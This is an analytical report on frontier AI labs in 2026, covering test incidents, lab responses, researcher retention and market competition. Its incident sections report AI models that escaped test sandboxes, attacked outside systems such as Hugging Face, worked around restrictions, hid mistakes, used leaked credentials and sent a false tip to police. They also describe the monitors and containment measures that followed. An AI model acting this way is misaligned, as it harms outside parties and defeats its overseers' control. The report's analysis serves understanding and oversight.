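| Main changes | Training pauses, wider monitoring, no live internet in frontier training | Paused tests, live blocking, rules for contractors, no live internet in internal evaluations |

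### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In a letter to Congress, it also described them as a misconfiguration. Somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, but the explanation also depended on Claude having believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. The main evidence for that belief was what Claude had written in its own reasoning.

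Anthropic later tested this assumption. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed what the model saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded in September that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

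In the July account, Anthropic took some comfort from its newest model, which was unreleased and had stopped attacking without being told to. But when researchers reran that case, the model usually kept attacking.

The first explanation was convenient for Anthropic, which sells Claude and was two months from answering investors' questions about it. But Anthropic publicly corrected the explanation within six weeks, using its own experiments. It also knew that METR was going to investigate, so it had a reason to be frank before someone else found the same problem.

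### Shared methods

The simplest explanation for four similar accidents is that the labs work in similar ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both removed safeguards from models trained to be persistent, gave them very hard or impossible tasks and relied on the sandbox to contain them. The safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

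A case at the UK's AI Security Institute supports this explanation. On August 4 the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so its sandbox didn't fail in the same way. But the institute is a government body with no product to launch, which suggests that a powerful model without its safeguards can cause similar incidents wherever it runs.

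The 2026 cases support Perrow's prediction fairly well, since labs with different cultures had similar accidents. They fit his idea of unavoidable accidents less well, because known precautions would have stopped several of them. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI already had a system that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it had by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

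### Competition

Shared methods don't explain why the labs left such gaps in their protections. The labs may have been moving too fast to check. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By spring 2026 the company was creating training environments, the simulated tasks a model learns from, faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded cheating. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents.

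In its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) also hinted at a trade-off, saying it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected, but that it could also improve some things internally.

Competition is a less convincing explanation for skipping the quickest precautions. It takes little time to confirm that a test machine can't reach the internet, or to tell a model which systems are off limits. Anthropic now requires its testing partners to do both. A company in a hurry might still skip these steps, but so might one that hadn't thought of them.

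### Weak safety culture

In its complaint, California blames OpenAI's culture, alleging that the company put growth and speed ahead of safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's own timeline is better evidence of a cultural problem. In late May, staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the crash in July didn't know how serious this was. This looks like Vaughan's structural secrecy. If they had known, OpenAI might have kept the tests switched off after July 5.

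Anthropic's failure was different. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new features. Indifference to safety is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the company overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by contractors, and generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It acknowledged in its July report that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk.

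OpenAI seems to have made a similar assumption, since it monitored most of its internal coding agents more closely than the models it was asking to carry out attacks. In Schein's sense, an unwritten belief that staff share is part of a company's culture even when rival companies share it too, so the explanations overlap. Shared methods best explain why all four labs had this type of accident, and a shared belief that testing was the safe part of the work may explain why the labs didn't question those methods. OpenAI's poor internal communication helps explain why its case became so much worse.

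### Did the labs respond differently?

If culture didn't prevent the accidents, it might still show in how each lab responded. On August 18 OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might cross the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company was moving resources to safety. Eight days after the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

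The new protections soon failed. On September 20 a research model found another gap and got limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for shutting it down failed too. But this time OpenAI's monitors detected the escape, and the same day the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In the summer it had taken nearly eight weeks to act on the first signs. The faster response is better evidence that OpenAI has learned than any of its promises, although one quick reaction under intense public attention doesn't establish a habit.

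OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November the company described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of its sandboxes. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. Staff can also halt a job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. Output stops by default if the control system breaks down. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before the public can. OpenAI doesn't claim that its sandboxes are impossible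 to escape.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs of trouble. It later added a monitor that can block a model's attempt to escape, and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. It also told testing partners to give a model instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of assurances that might be false ("You do not have internet access").

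In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

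The two companies responded in much the same way. Both stopped some work, invited METR in, added live monitoring and restricted internet access. OpenAI probably gave up more research time, but its accident was also worse, so this doesn't show that it cares more about safety. Neither company's reputation for openness predicted its behaviour very well. OpenAI identified its own connection to the attack and disclosed it within a day, while Anthropic was slow to report the police tip. But OpenAI later dismissed the researcher who had been METR's main contact for the investigation, over what it called a breach of trust.

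Anthropic was better placed to respond calmly because OpenAI had disclosed first. Anthropic presented its own discovery as coming from a "proactive review", in contrast to OpenAI's case, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted that review. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have found its incidents for months.

### Why incident counts can't rank the labs

Ranking the labs by the number of main break-ins they had disclosed gave different results two months apart in 2026. At the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed three, OpenAI one, and Google and Meta none, so Anthropic ranked as the most dangerous lab and Google and Meta as the safest. The ranking was different by the end of September because Google and Meta had confirmed their own cases.

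An incident is counted only if somebody looks for it, recognises it and reports it. If Anthropic had not searched its records in July, its count would have stayed at zero for longer, because the two victims it first reached had not noticed anything. It later widened the search to about 481 million records, scanned them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the first four, but a company that searches this thoroughly will usually find more minor incidents than one that doesn't.

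OpenAI's figures show how much the number of publicly known incidents depends on what a company discloses. In September it described six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, in which models had hidden mistakes, used leaked credentials or uploaded files to public websites. California then alleged that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had disclosed only 28 of them. If that is right, OpenAI had not disclosed about two-thirds of them. But the 80 can't be compared with Anthropic's four, because a "loss of control" may be much less serious than a break-in at another company.

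The number of incidents at a lab also depends on how many tests it runs. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a lab that ran 100,000 such tests should expect about four break-ins, while a lab that ran 5,000 would probably have none and would look safer only because it had tested less.

Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no explicit standards for disclosure, so OpenAI has set its own. It promises to report straightforward incidents within six working days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It allows longer for complex cases that involve other organisations. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. These rules are useful, but they will make OpenAI's count of disclosed incidents rise faster than the count at a rival without such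 rules.

### What the June rankings missed

The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for a week, and Anthropic's January case and the earliest of its other three had already happened. Neither the reviewers nor Anthropic had any way of knowing this, and Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models could behave so badly.

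All four companies had an incident, regardless of their rank in the index. The index did rank Anthropic above OpenAI, whose incident was more serious, but a random ordering of two labs has an even chance of being right. The reviewers gave all three leaders the same C+ for risk assessment, and that judgement has proved more accurate than the overall ranking.

### The regulators' turn

The European Commission is now considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic under the EU's AI Act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

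Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies. A partner at the Irish law firm William Fry argues that it clearly excludes development and testing, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the act covers a model once it escapes from a test and affects the European market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which has European customers. The official's reading makes more sense as policy, because an experiment can damage other people's systems even if the company intended to keep it private.

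The Commission has also asked both companies how many incidents they had and how many affected the EU, but its spokesman refused to publish the numbers. Those figures would allow a fairer comparison than the labs' voluntary reports if everyone used the same definition of an incident. If the Commission questions only the companies that have described their failures at length, other labs might conclude that it is safer not to search for incidents. The nuclear advisers gave managers a similar warning about punishing staff who admit mistakes. The Commission could reduce that risk by asking every frontier lab the same questions, including how many test records it has searched.

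## Does culture explain where researchers go and stay?

Anthropic loses researchers more slowly than OpenAI does, and far more people have moved to it from OpenAI and Google DeepMind than have gone the other way. Many observers credit Anthropic's culture, but the company has also grown faster than its rivals, and its shares have gained more than OpenAI's. Either fact could explain the pattern even if researchers didn't care how the company works.

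### What SignalFire found on LinkedIn

The most widely quoted numbers come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It found that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic hired were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

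SignalFire took its dates from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and sometimes forget to update. The Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI group separately. DeepMind's figure may be a little too high. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, during which it paid them to do nothing. These researchers could have resigned and still listed DeepMind as their employer.

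Anthropic's 80 per cent also came from a small group. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counted 85 staff at the start of what was probably 2023 and 300 later that year. Anyone who had completed two years when SignalFire published in May 2025 must have joined by May 2023, so the figure probably describes between 100 and 200 people. For a group of 100, the standard error would be about 4 points, twice Anthropic's lead over DeepMind. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is much harder to explain by chance.

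Company size matters even more for moves between labs. Suppose every employee at OpenAI and Anthropic has the same 2 per cent chance of switching to the other company each year. With the staff numbers Pasricha reported, 770 at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, about 15 people would go to Anthropic and 6 to OpenAI, a ratio of 2.6 to 1 even though nobody prefers either lab. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for size. If it didn't, the preference for Anthropic over OpenAI was closer to 3 to 1 than 8 to 1.

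The same problem could account for nearly all of DeepMind's ratio. The lab had roughly 4,000 staff in 2024, judging by the protest letter that about 5 per cent of them signed. If Anthropic averaged 400 over 2023 and 2024, the difference in size alone would produce a ratio of 10 to 1. SignalFire partly concedes this, since it expected some movement from DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team to a fashionable start-up.

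SignalFire mostly attributes Anthropic's retention rate to its culture, especially the autonomy it gives researchers and its lack of "title politics". The firm doesn't appear to own part of any frontier lab. It invests in younger companies that apply AI and names no lab among its notable investments. Fenwick, a law firm that worked on Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in 2025, doesn't name SignalFire among the investors either. But SignalFire also helps start-ups recruit, and its *Venture capital engineered to ignite your growth* advertises an article on what they can learn from Anthropic's retention rate. It may therefore have a reason to emphasise culture, which start-ups can copy more easily than a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars.

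DeepMind's 78 per cent retention does not fit the cultural explanation well. Its staff often call it bureaucratic, yet it kept people almost as well as Anthropic did. OpenAI's lower figure may also reflect one bad year, because the period includes Altman's dismissal in November 2023 and the departures from its Superalignment team in 2024. Newer retention or flow figures could test this, but the new edition, SignalFire (2026), gives none for the labs.

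### Hires for every departure

Zeki Data, a British data company, has more recent numbers. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers and non-technical staff. Zeki gave the analysis to Nolan, who reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

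These ratios exaggerate how much better the growing labs are at keeping people. Two labs that each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10 of them have the same departure rate. If one grows by 20 per cent, it must hire 30 people, or 3 for each departure. If the other grows by 150 per cent, it must hire 160, or 16 for each departure.

We can remove most of this effect with a little algebra. Suppose a lab starts the year with N researchers, D of them leave, and it hires r people for every departure. The lab then grows by rD − D. If its growth rate is g, that increase equals gN, so the share of researchers who leave, D/N, is g/(r − 1).

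According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. The formula gives departure rates of about 7 per cent for Anthropic (1.52/21) and about 21 per cent for OpenAI (0.97/4.7). OpenAI's researchers were about three times as likely to leave, which is still a large difference, though smaller than the difference in the raw ratios.

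| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% |
| Yearly loss implied by that figure | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | 12 in spring 2023, 2 in summer 2026 |
| Yearly growth in research staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% |
| Yearly loss implied by Zeki's data | 7% | 21% | Too uncertain |

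The calculation is rough because the hiring ratios are for 2025, while the growth rates are averages since 2022. If Anthropic's research staff had tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's grew by half, the departure rates would be nearly equal, at about 10 and 11 per cent. The calculation also divides a whole year's departures by the staff each lab had in January. Dividing by average staff over the year lowers the rates to about 4 and 14 per cent. But SignalFire's retention figures, which come from different years and a different method, support the same order.

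The mismatch is too large for DeepMind's result to be reliable. The formula gives a departure rate of 27 per cent with the latest ratio and 2.5 per cent with the 2023 ratio. Zeki compiled its data before the summer quarter had ended, and several of the lab's best-known researchers left in that quarter. If the lab's growth had slowed to 10 per cent, the current departure rate would be 10 per cent, close to what SignalFire's figure implies for earlier years.

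Fast growth can also lower the departure rate itself, because newer researchers may have strong financial reasons to wait before leaving. At 152 per cent growth a year, no more than a sixth of Anthropic's researchers can have been there for two years. When Anthropic let staff sell $5–6 billion of shares before its listing, for example, only people with at least a year's service could take part, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

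### Pay and shares

Anthropic's shares gave its staff an unusually good reason to stay. The company's valuation rose more than fivefold, from $183 billion in its 2025 funding round, by spring 2026. OpenAI's rose by about 70 per cent from the $500 billion that People Matters reports for a 2025 staff share sale. Share prices rose less than the valuations because both companies issued new shares, but a researcher choosing between the labs in 2025 would still have done much better financially at Anthropic.

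In *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, Fore (2026) calculates that the company's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion at the listing price, or $44 million each on average. The average is misleading because early employees own so much. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million, so a typical employee probably has about that much. Fortune (2026) also reported base pay above $400,000 and concern at the company about what sudden wealth would do to its staff.

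Anthropic's shares can't easily explain SignalFire's older figures. In 2023 OpenAI was the more famous and more valuable company, and people still left it for Anthropic more often than the reverse. Some were following former colleagues, and some, like Jan Leike, disagreed with OpenAI about safety. These moves are the best evidence that Anthropic's purpose attracted people before its shares did. OpenAI's wealth may also have contributed, since staff who had already sold valuable shares could afford to leave.

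Equity also makes high retention a doubtful sign of a healthy safety culture. Someone who has lost faith in a lab may stay to receive another year of equity, and retention data would not distinguish them from a satisfied employee. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, but we don't know how many people agreed with him and stayed.

### Meta's offers and Thinking Machines' losses

In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to join the "superintelligence" unit it was building. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, a tally that software compiled from press reports, lists 50 moves between labs, of which 26 took place that June and July. The most common move was from OpenAI to Meta, with 14. The tally misses people too little known for the press to cover, but the timing leaves little doubt that the offers worked.

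Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers individually, so people who stayed at Anthropic turned down more money than they would have at a lab that matched them. They may have stayed out of loyalty, but staying was also an excellent investment because Anthropic's valuation rose so much. To distinguish loyalty from financial motives, we would need to know how many people Meta approached at each lab, what it offered them, and what they expected their existing shares to be worth.

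Thinking Machines Lab is evidence that a strong founding team does not always hold together by itself. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started it with a group she had chosen, including about twenty people from OpenAI. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Within months, co-founder Andrew Tulloch had left for Meta. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team.

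*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives several possible reasons for the departures from Thinking Machines. Larger companies could offer more cash, safer shares and more computing power. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines' staff said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", although some people were also frustrated with the company's direction. Zoph and Thinking Machines disagree about why he left.

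Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded to build safe AI without the distraction of products, also lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Zoph had left OpenAI again by June and joined Google DeepMind in August, according to Keenable's tally. People who change employers this often are probably responding to particular offers and projects, since it's unlikely that each lab's culture changed enough to explain every move.

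### Why people left Google

In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its most famous researchers within days. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini and had helped invent the transformer design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion in the deal that brought him and some colleagues back from his start-up, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

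Neither Shazeer nor Jumper has explained his decision publicly. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, doubts that money was the main reason, because both men were already very well paid. Kahn has interviewed Jumper many times and thinks Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. Anthropic was planning more work in biology at the time. Kahn's view is an informed guess, and he also notes that shares in a company about to list offered far more wealth than a Google salary.

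Culture is too easy an explanation for these departures. Shazeer first left Google in 2021 because it was too slow to turn research into products. Many of DeepMind's older scientists complain that DeepMind now puts products ahead of research. If both complaints count as evidence of a bad culture, Google would have seemed to have one whether it favoured research or products. A more useful explanation would identify which researchers wanted which change, then check whether they left when they didn't get it.

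Research freedom explains some of the moves better than others. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence. In August Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left to start Discovery Loop. Founders can choose their own problems unless their investors object. But freedom to publish is an unlikely reason to join OpenAI or Anthropic, since both labs are more secretive than DeepMind.

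The destinations suggest money mattered at least as much as culture. Zeki found that 25 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Meta has neither Anthropic's sense of mission nor DeepMind's scientific reputation, but it attracted almost as many of them as Anthropic. Google seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since it gave some researchers stock they could turn into cash unusually quickly.

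Some of the figures make Google's losses look worse than they are. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. That is about 11 per cent a year since the paper came out in 2021, roughly the rate that SignalFire's data implies for the whole lab. Zeki also reported a "net loss" in language models because 19.2 per cent of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6 per cent of joiners. But if DeepMind hires two people for every one who leaves, it gains about 31 language model specialists for every 19 it loses.

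DeepMind's share of research hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Some of that fall would have happened whatever DeepMind's culture, because Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral had barely begun to recruit there at the start of that period.

Prestige may be the easiest explanation to test. When Shazeer and Jumper left, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five, and ambitious researchers like to work on the best model. Google has since released the much stronger Gemini 4. If prestige was the problem, Google's hiring ratio should recover over the next year even if the bureaucracy and the focus on products remain.

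### What Anthropic's listing could reveal

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many employees would leave. Many of Anthropic's staff no longer need to work. If they stay anyway, culture becomes a much more convincing explanation, though some may just enjoy building powerful models and feel no particular attachment to Anthropic.

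Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave too soon, give staff a much stronger reason to stay at Anthropic than the dates when they can sell shares they already own. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) adds that more shares become available after each later set of results, until holders can sell all of them. Former employees could also sell on the first day, so people don't have to stay at Anthropic to sell shares they already own.

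A good study would therefore check whether people leave soon after large grants vest. If they do, they were probably staying for the shares. It would also record where they go. A researcher who retires at 35 reveals little about Anthropic's culture, but one who gives up further stock to join OpenAI or Google probably prefers something there. People hired after the listing would be a useful comparison group, because they can't expect their shares to multiply in value as their colleagues' did. If Anthropic still recruits them easily and keeps them for two years, early shares were not the main attraction.

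Only Anthropic has all of this information. US rules require a public company to describe its workforce but not to publish how many people leave, so outsiders may have to rely on LinkedIn again. A winter with few departures would be weak evidence of loyalty, because staff can't sell most of their shares before the 2026 results and many will have grants that vest even later.

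## Has culture decided which lab leads the market?

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). In June, Bloomberg had described the company as "once viewed as an underdog to OpenAI" (*Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026).

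Anthropic's focus on coding explains more of this change than its culture does, although culture probably helped and many commentators credit it. OpenAI has also recovered much of the ground it lost, without any obvious improvement in its own culture.

### The case for culture

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued in June that Anthropic has "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". In his view, researchers get to build something they expect to be enormously powerful and to feel that they are the responsible people to do it, and the policies that follow from this belief also tend to be good for sales. Thompson thinks the company sincerely believes its safety arguments. He compares it with Apple, which he says has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and has often been right. He wrote that OpenAI had been "at war with itself" since ChatGPT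 turned it from a research lab into a consumer company almost by accident, and that it had lost a lot of talent to Anthropic.

In *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, a column from early 2026, Olson argues that a workforce obsessed with one mission avoids the friction that slows down large technology companies. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees, half as many as OpenAI, but launched more than 30 products and features in January.

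Hobart, writing in November, puts more weight on strategy. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had helped write a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. The company bet on that finding from the start. It also sold first to software engineers, who turned out to be ideal customers.

The most detailed version of the argument is *拆解Anthropic* (2026), from 海外独角兽, a newsletter run by a Chinese investment firm. It combines strategy and culture, and calls Anthropic's culture the hardest part of the company to copy.

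These writers mix together three possible reasons for Anthropic's lead: shared belief, a narrow focus on coding and business customers, and a reputation for safety. If shared belief matters most, Anthropic should stay ahead even after rivals copy its strategy. If focus matters most, a rival should catch up once it drops its side projects. If customers are paying for safety, they should leave a lab after a serious safety failure.

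### Which lab is ahead?

| Late 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's rank at Artificial Analysis, mid-November | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | Not reported separately |
| Operating loss, July to September | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion | Not reported separately |
| Users | No comparable figure | 1.2 billion a week | 1 billion a month (Gemini app) |
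| Valuation | $1.76 trillion on its first day, nearer $1 trillion nine days later | $1.25 trillion, sought in a funding round | Part of Alphabet |

The lead in capability is small and changes often. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, the research group Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equalled roughly four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

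Anthropic's lead in revenue is much larger, although the two companies count differently. Anthropic includes everything its cloud partners sell, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (凤凰网, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, 2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026). If the proportion was the same in the third quarter and the partners kept a third of those sales, Anthropic's own share would be about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

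But Anthropic has been ahead for only two quarters. The growth rates in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (Hobart and 孙, 2026) imply that in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion and Anthropic's about $4.7 billion. In the second quarter, OpenAI's revenue rose by 17 per cent and Anthropic's by 144 per cent. Anthropic's culture can't have changed much in three months, so something else must explain the timing, even if culture put the company in a position to benefit.

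OpenAI is still far ahead of Anthropic among consumers. About 8.5 per cent of its weekly users pay, which is nearly 100 million people. Google counts anyone who opens the Gemini app once a month as a user, which is a looser standard than OpenAI's.

### Does shared belief make a company faster?

Fried reports that Anthropic earns $6.6 million a year per employee, only slightly less than the chipmaker Nvidia. This seems to support Olson's claim that Anthropic does more with fewer people. When she wrote, however, the two labs' revenue per employee differed little. Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about $2 billion, or $1 million for each of its 2,000 employees. OpenAI had about twice as many staff and probably earned between $3.8 billion and $5.7 billion that quarter, or $1 million to $1.4 million per employee.

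Since then Anthropic's workforce has more than doubled, and its quarterly revenue per employee has roughly tripled. A sudden rise in demand for its coding tools fits these numbers better than the culture of a small, like-minded workforce does. If that culture were the main reason for Anthropic's efficiency, we would expect efficiency to fall as thousands of people joined, many of them after the shares had become valuable.

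Launch counts don't settle the question either. Google has 183,000 employees and a search business to protect, so it would probably be slower than Anthropic whatever its staff believed. OpenAI is a fairer comparison, and it has also built quickly, with about seventeen people making Codex in seven weeks. Anthropic's speed may also be a result of its good models rather than a cause of them, since Hobart considers the company itself the most important early user of its coding tools.

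The newsletter 海外独角兽 has a more specific explanation. Building a reliable coding agent takes a lot of dull work, such as cleaning data, which rarely makes anyone famous. The newsletter says OpenAI's best researchers preferred to work on original ideas, whereas Anthropic could get hundreds of people to do the dull work because they cared more about the mission than about personal credit. This is the most convincing version of the culture argument because it connects a belief to a particular task and product. But it rests mainly on the newsletter's conversations with researchers, and outsiders have no figures on how the labs divide such work.

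### The bet on coding

Coding suits language models unusually well. A developer can quickly test whether a program works, so the results are useful for training. Customers' work on real software can help improve the next model, and a model that writes good code also speeds up the lab's own research.

It is also lucrative, because most customers pay by usage. Hobart notes that the heaviest business users of Claude Code, those at the 95th percentile, spend about twenty times as much a month as business users who don't use it. Some of the software they write also calls Claude when it runs, which brings in more revenue later.

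The newsletter 海外独角兽, which admires Anthropic, calls the company's choice to focus on coding half foresight and half luck. Anthropic's head of growth says a co-founder wrote an internal document in 2021 arguing for concentrating on coding. According to the newsletter, Anthropic was struggling to raise money at the time and needed a business that could pay for its research. Once funding became easier, it set the idea aside and worked on a general model. After ChatGPT took the consumer market, Anthropic turned, with some regret, to business customers. It deliberately strengthened coding in Claude 3 and invested more when customers liked Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

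OpenAI reportedly had about 300 internal projects at one point. The newsletter blames Sam Altman's years as a start-up investor, which taught him to back many projects at once. That may be right, but the same habit also led to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched as a modest research preview. A company pursuing only one project in 2022 might not have built it.

In 2026 OpenAI copied the narrower strategy. It dropped its video app, Sora, in the spring and moved resources to Codex. According to 孙, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Yahoo Finance that business revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue grew by 20 per cent. Each now makes up about half of total revenue, so business revenue must have risen from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for about three-quarters of the company's growth. This is good evidence that focus helps, because a rival adopted it and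 improved within months.

### Money, computing power and distribution

Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite having raised only about a third as much money by mid-2026, according to 海外独角兽. It also beat Alphabet, which is much richer than either company. Having more money therefore doesn't explain Anthropic's lead, and this supports the people who credit strategy or culture.

Limited computing power has kept Anthropic from taking full advantage of its success. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that buying capacity at short notice turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. Growth also slowed that quarter, according to the amended share filing covered in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX, one of Anthropic's largest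 suppliers, could receive up to $120.5 billion through 2029 under a deal that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, the company's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Many of its customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic must make minimum payments for computing power even if it doesn't use it. A few bad quarters could therefore seriously damage the company, however committed its staff are.

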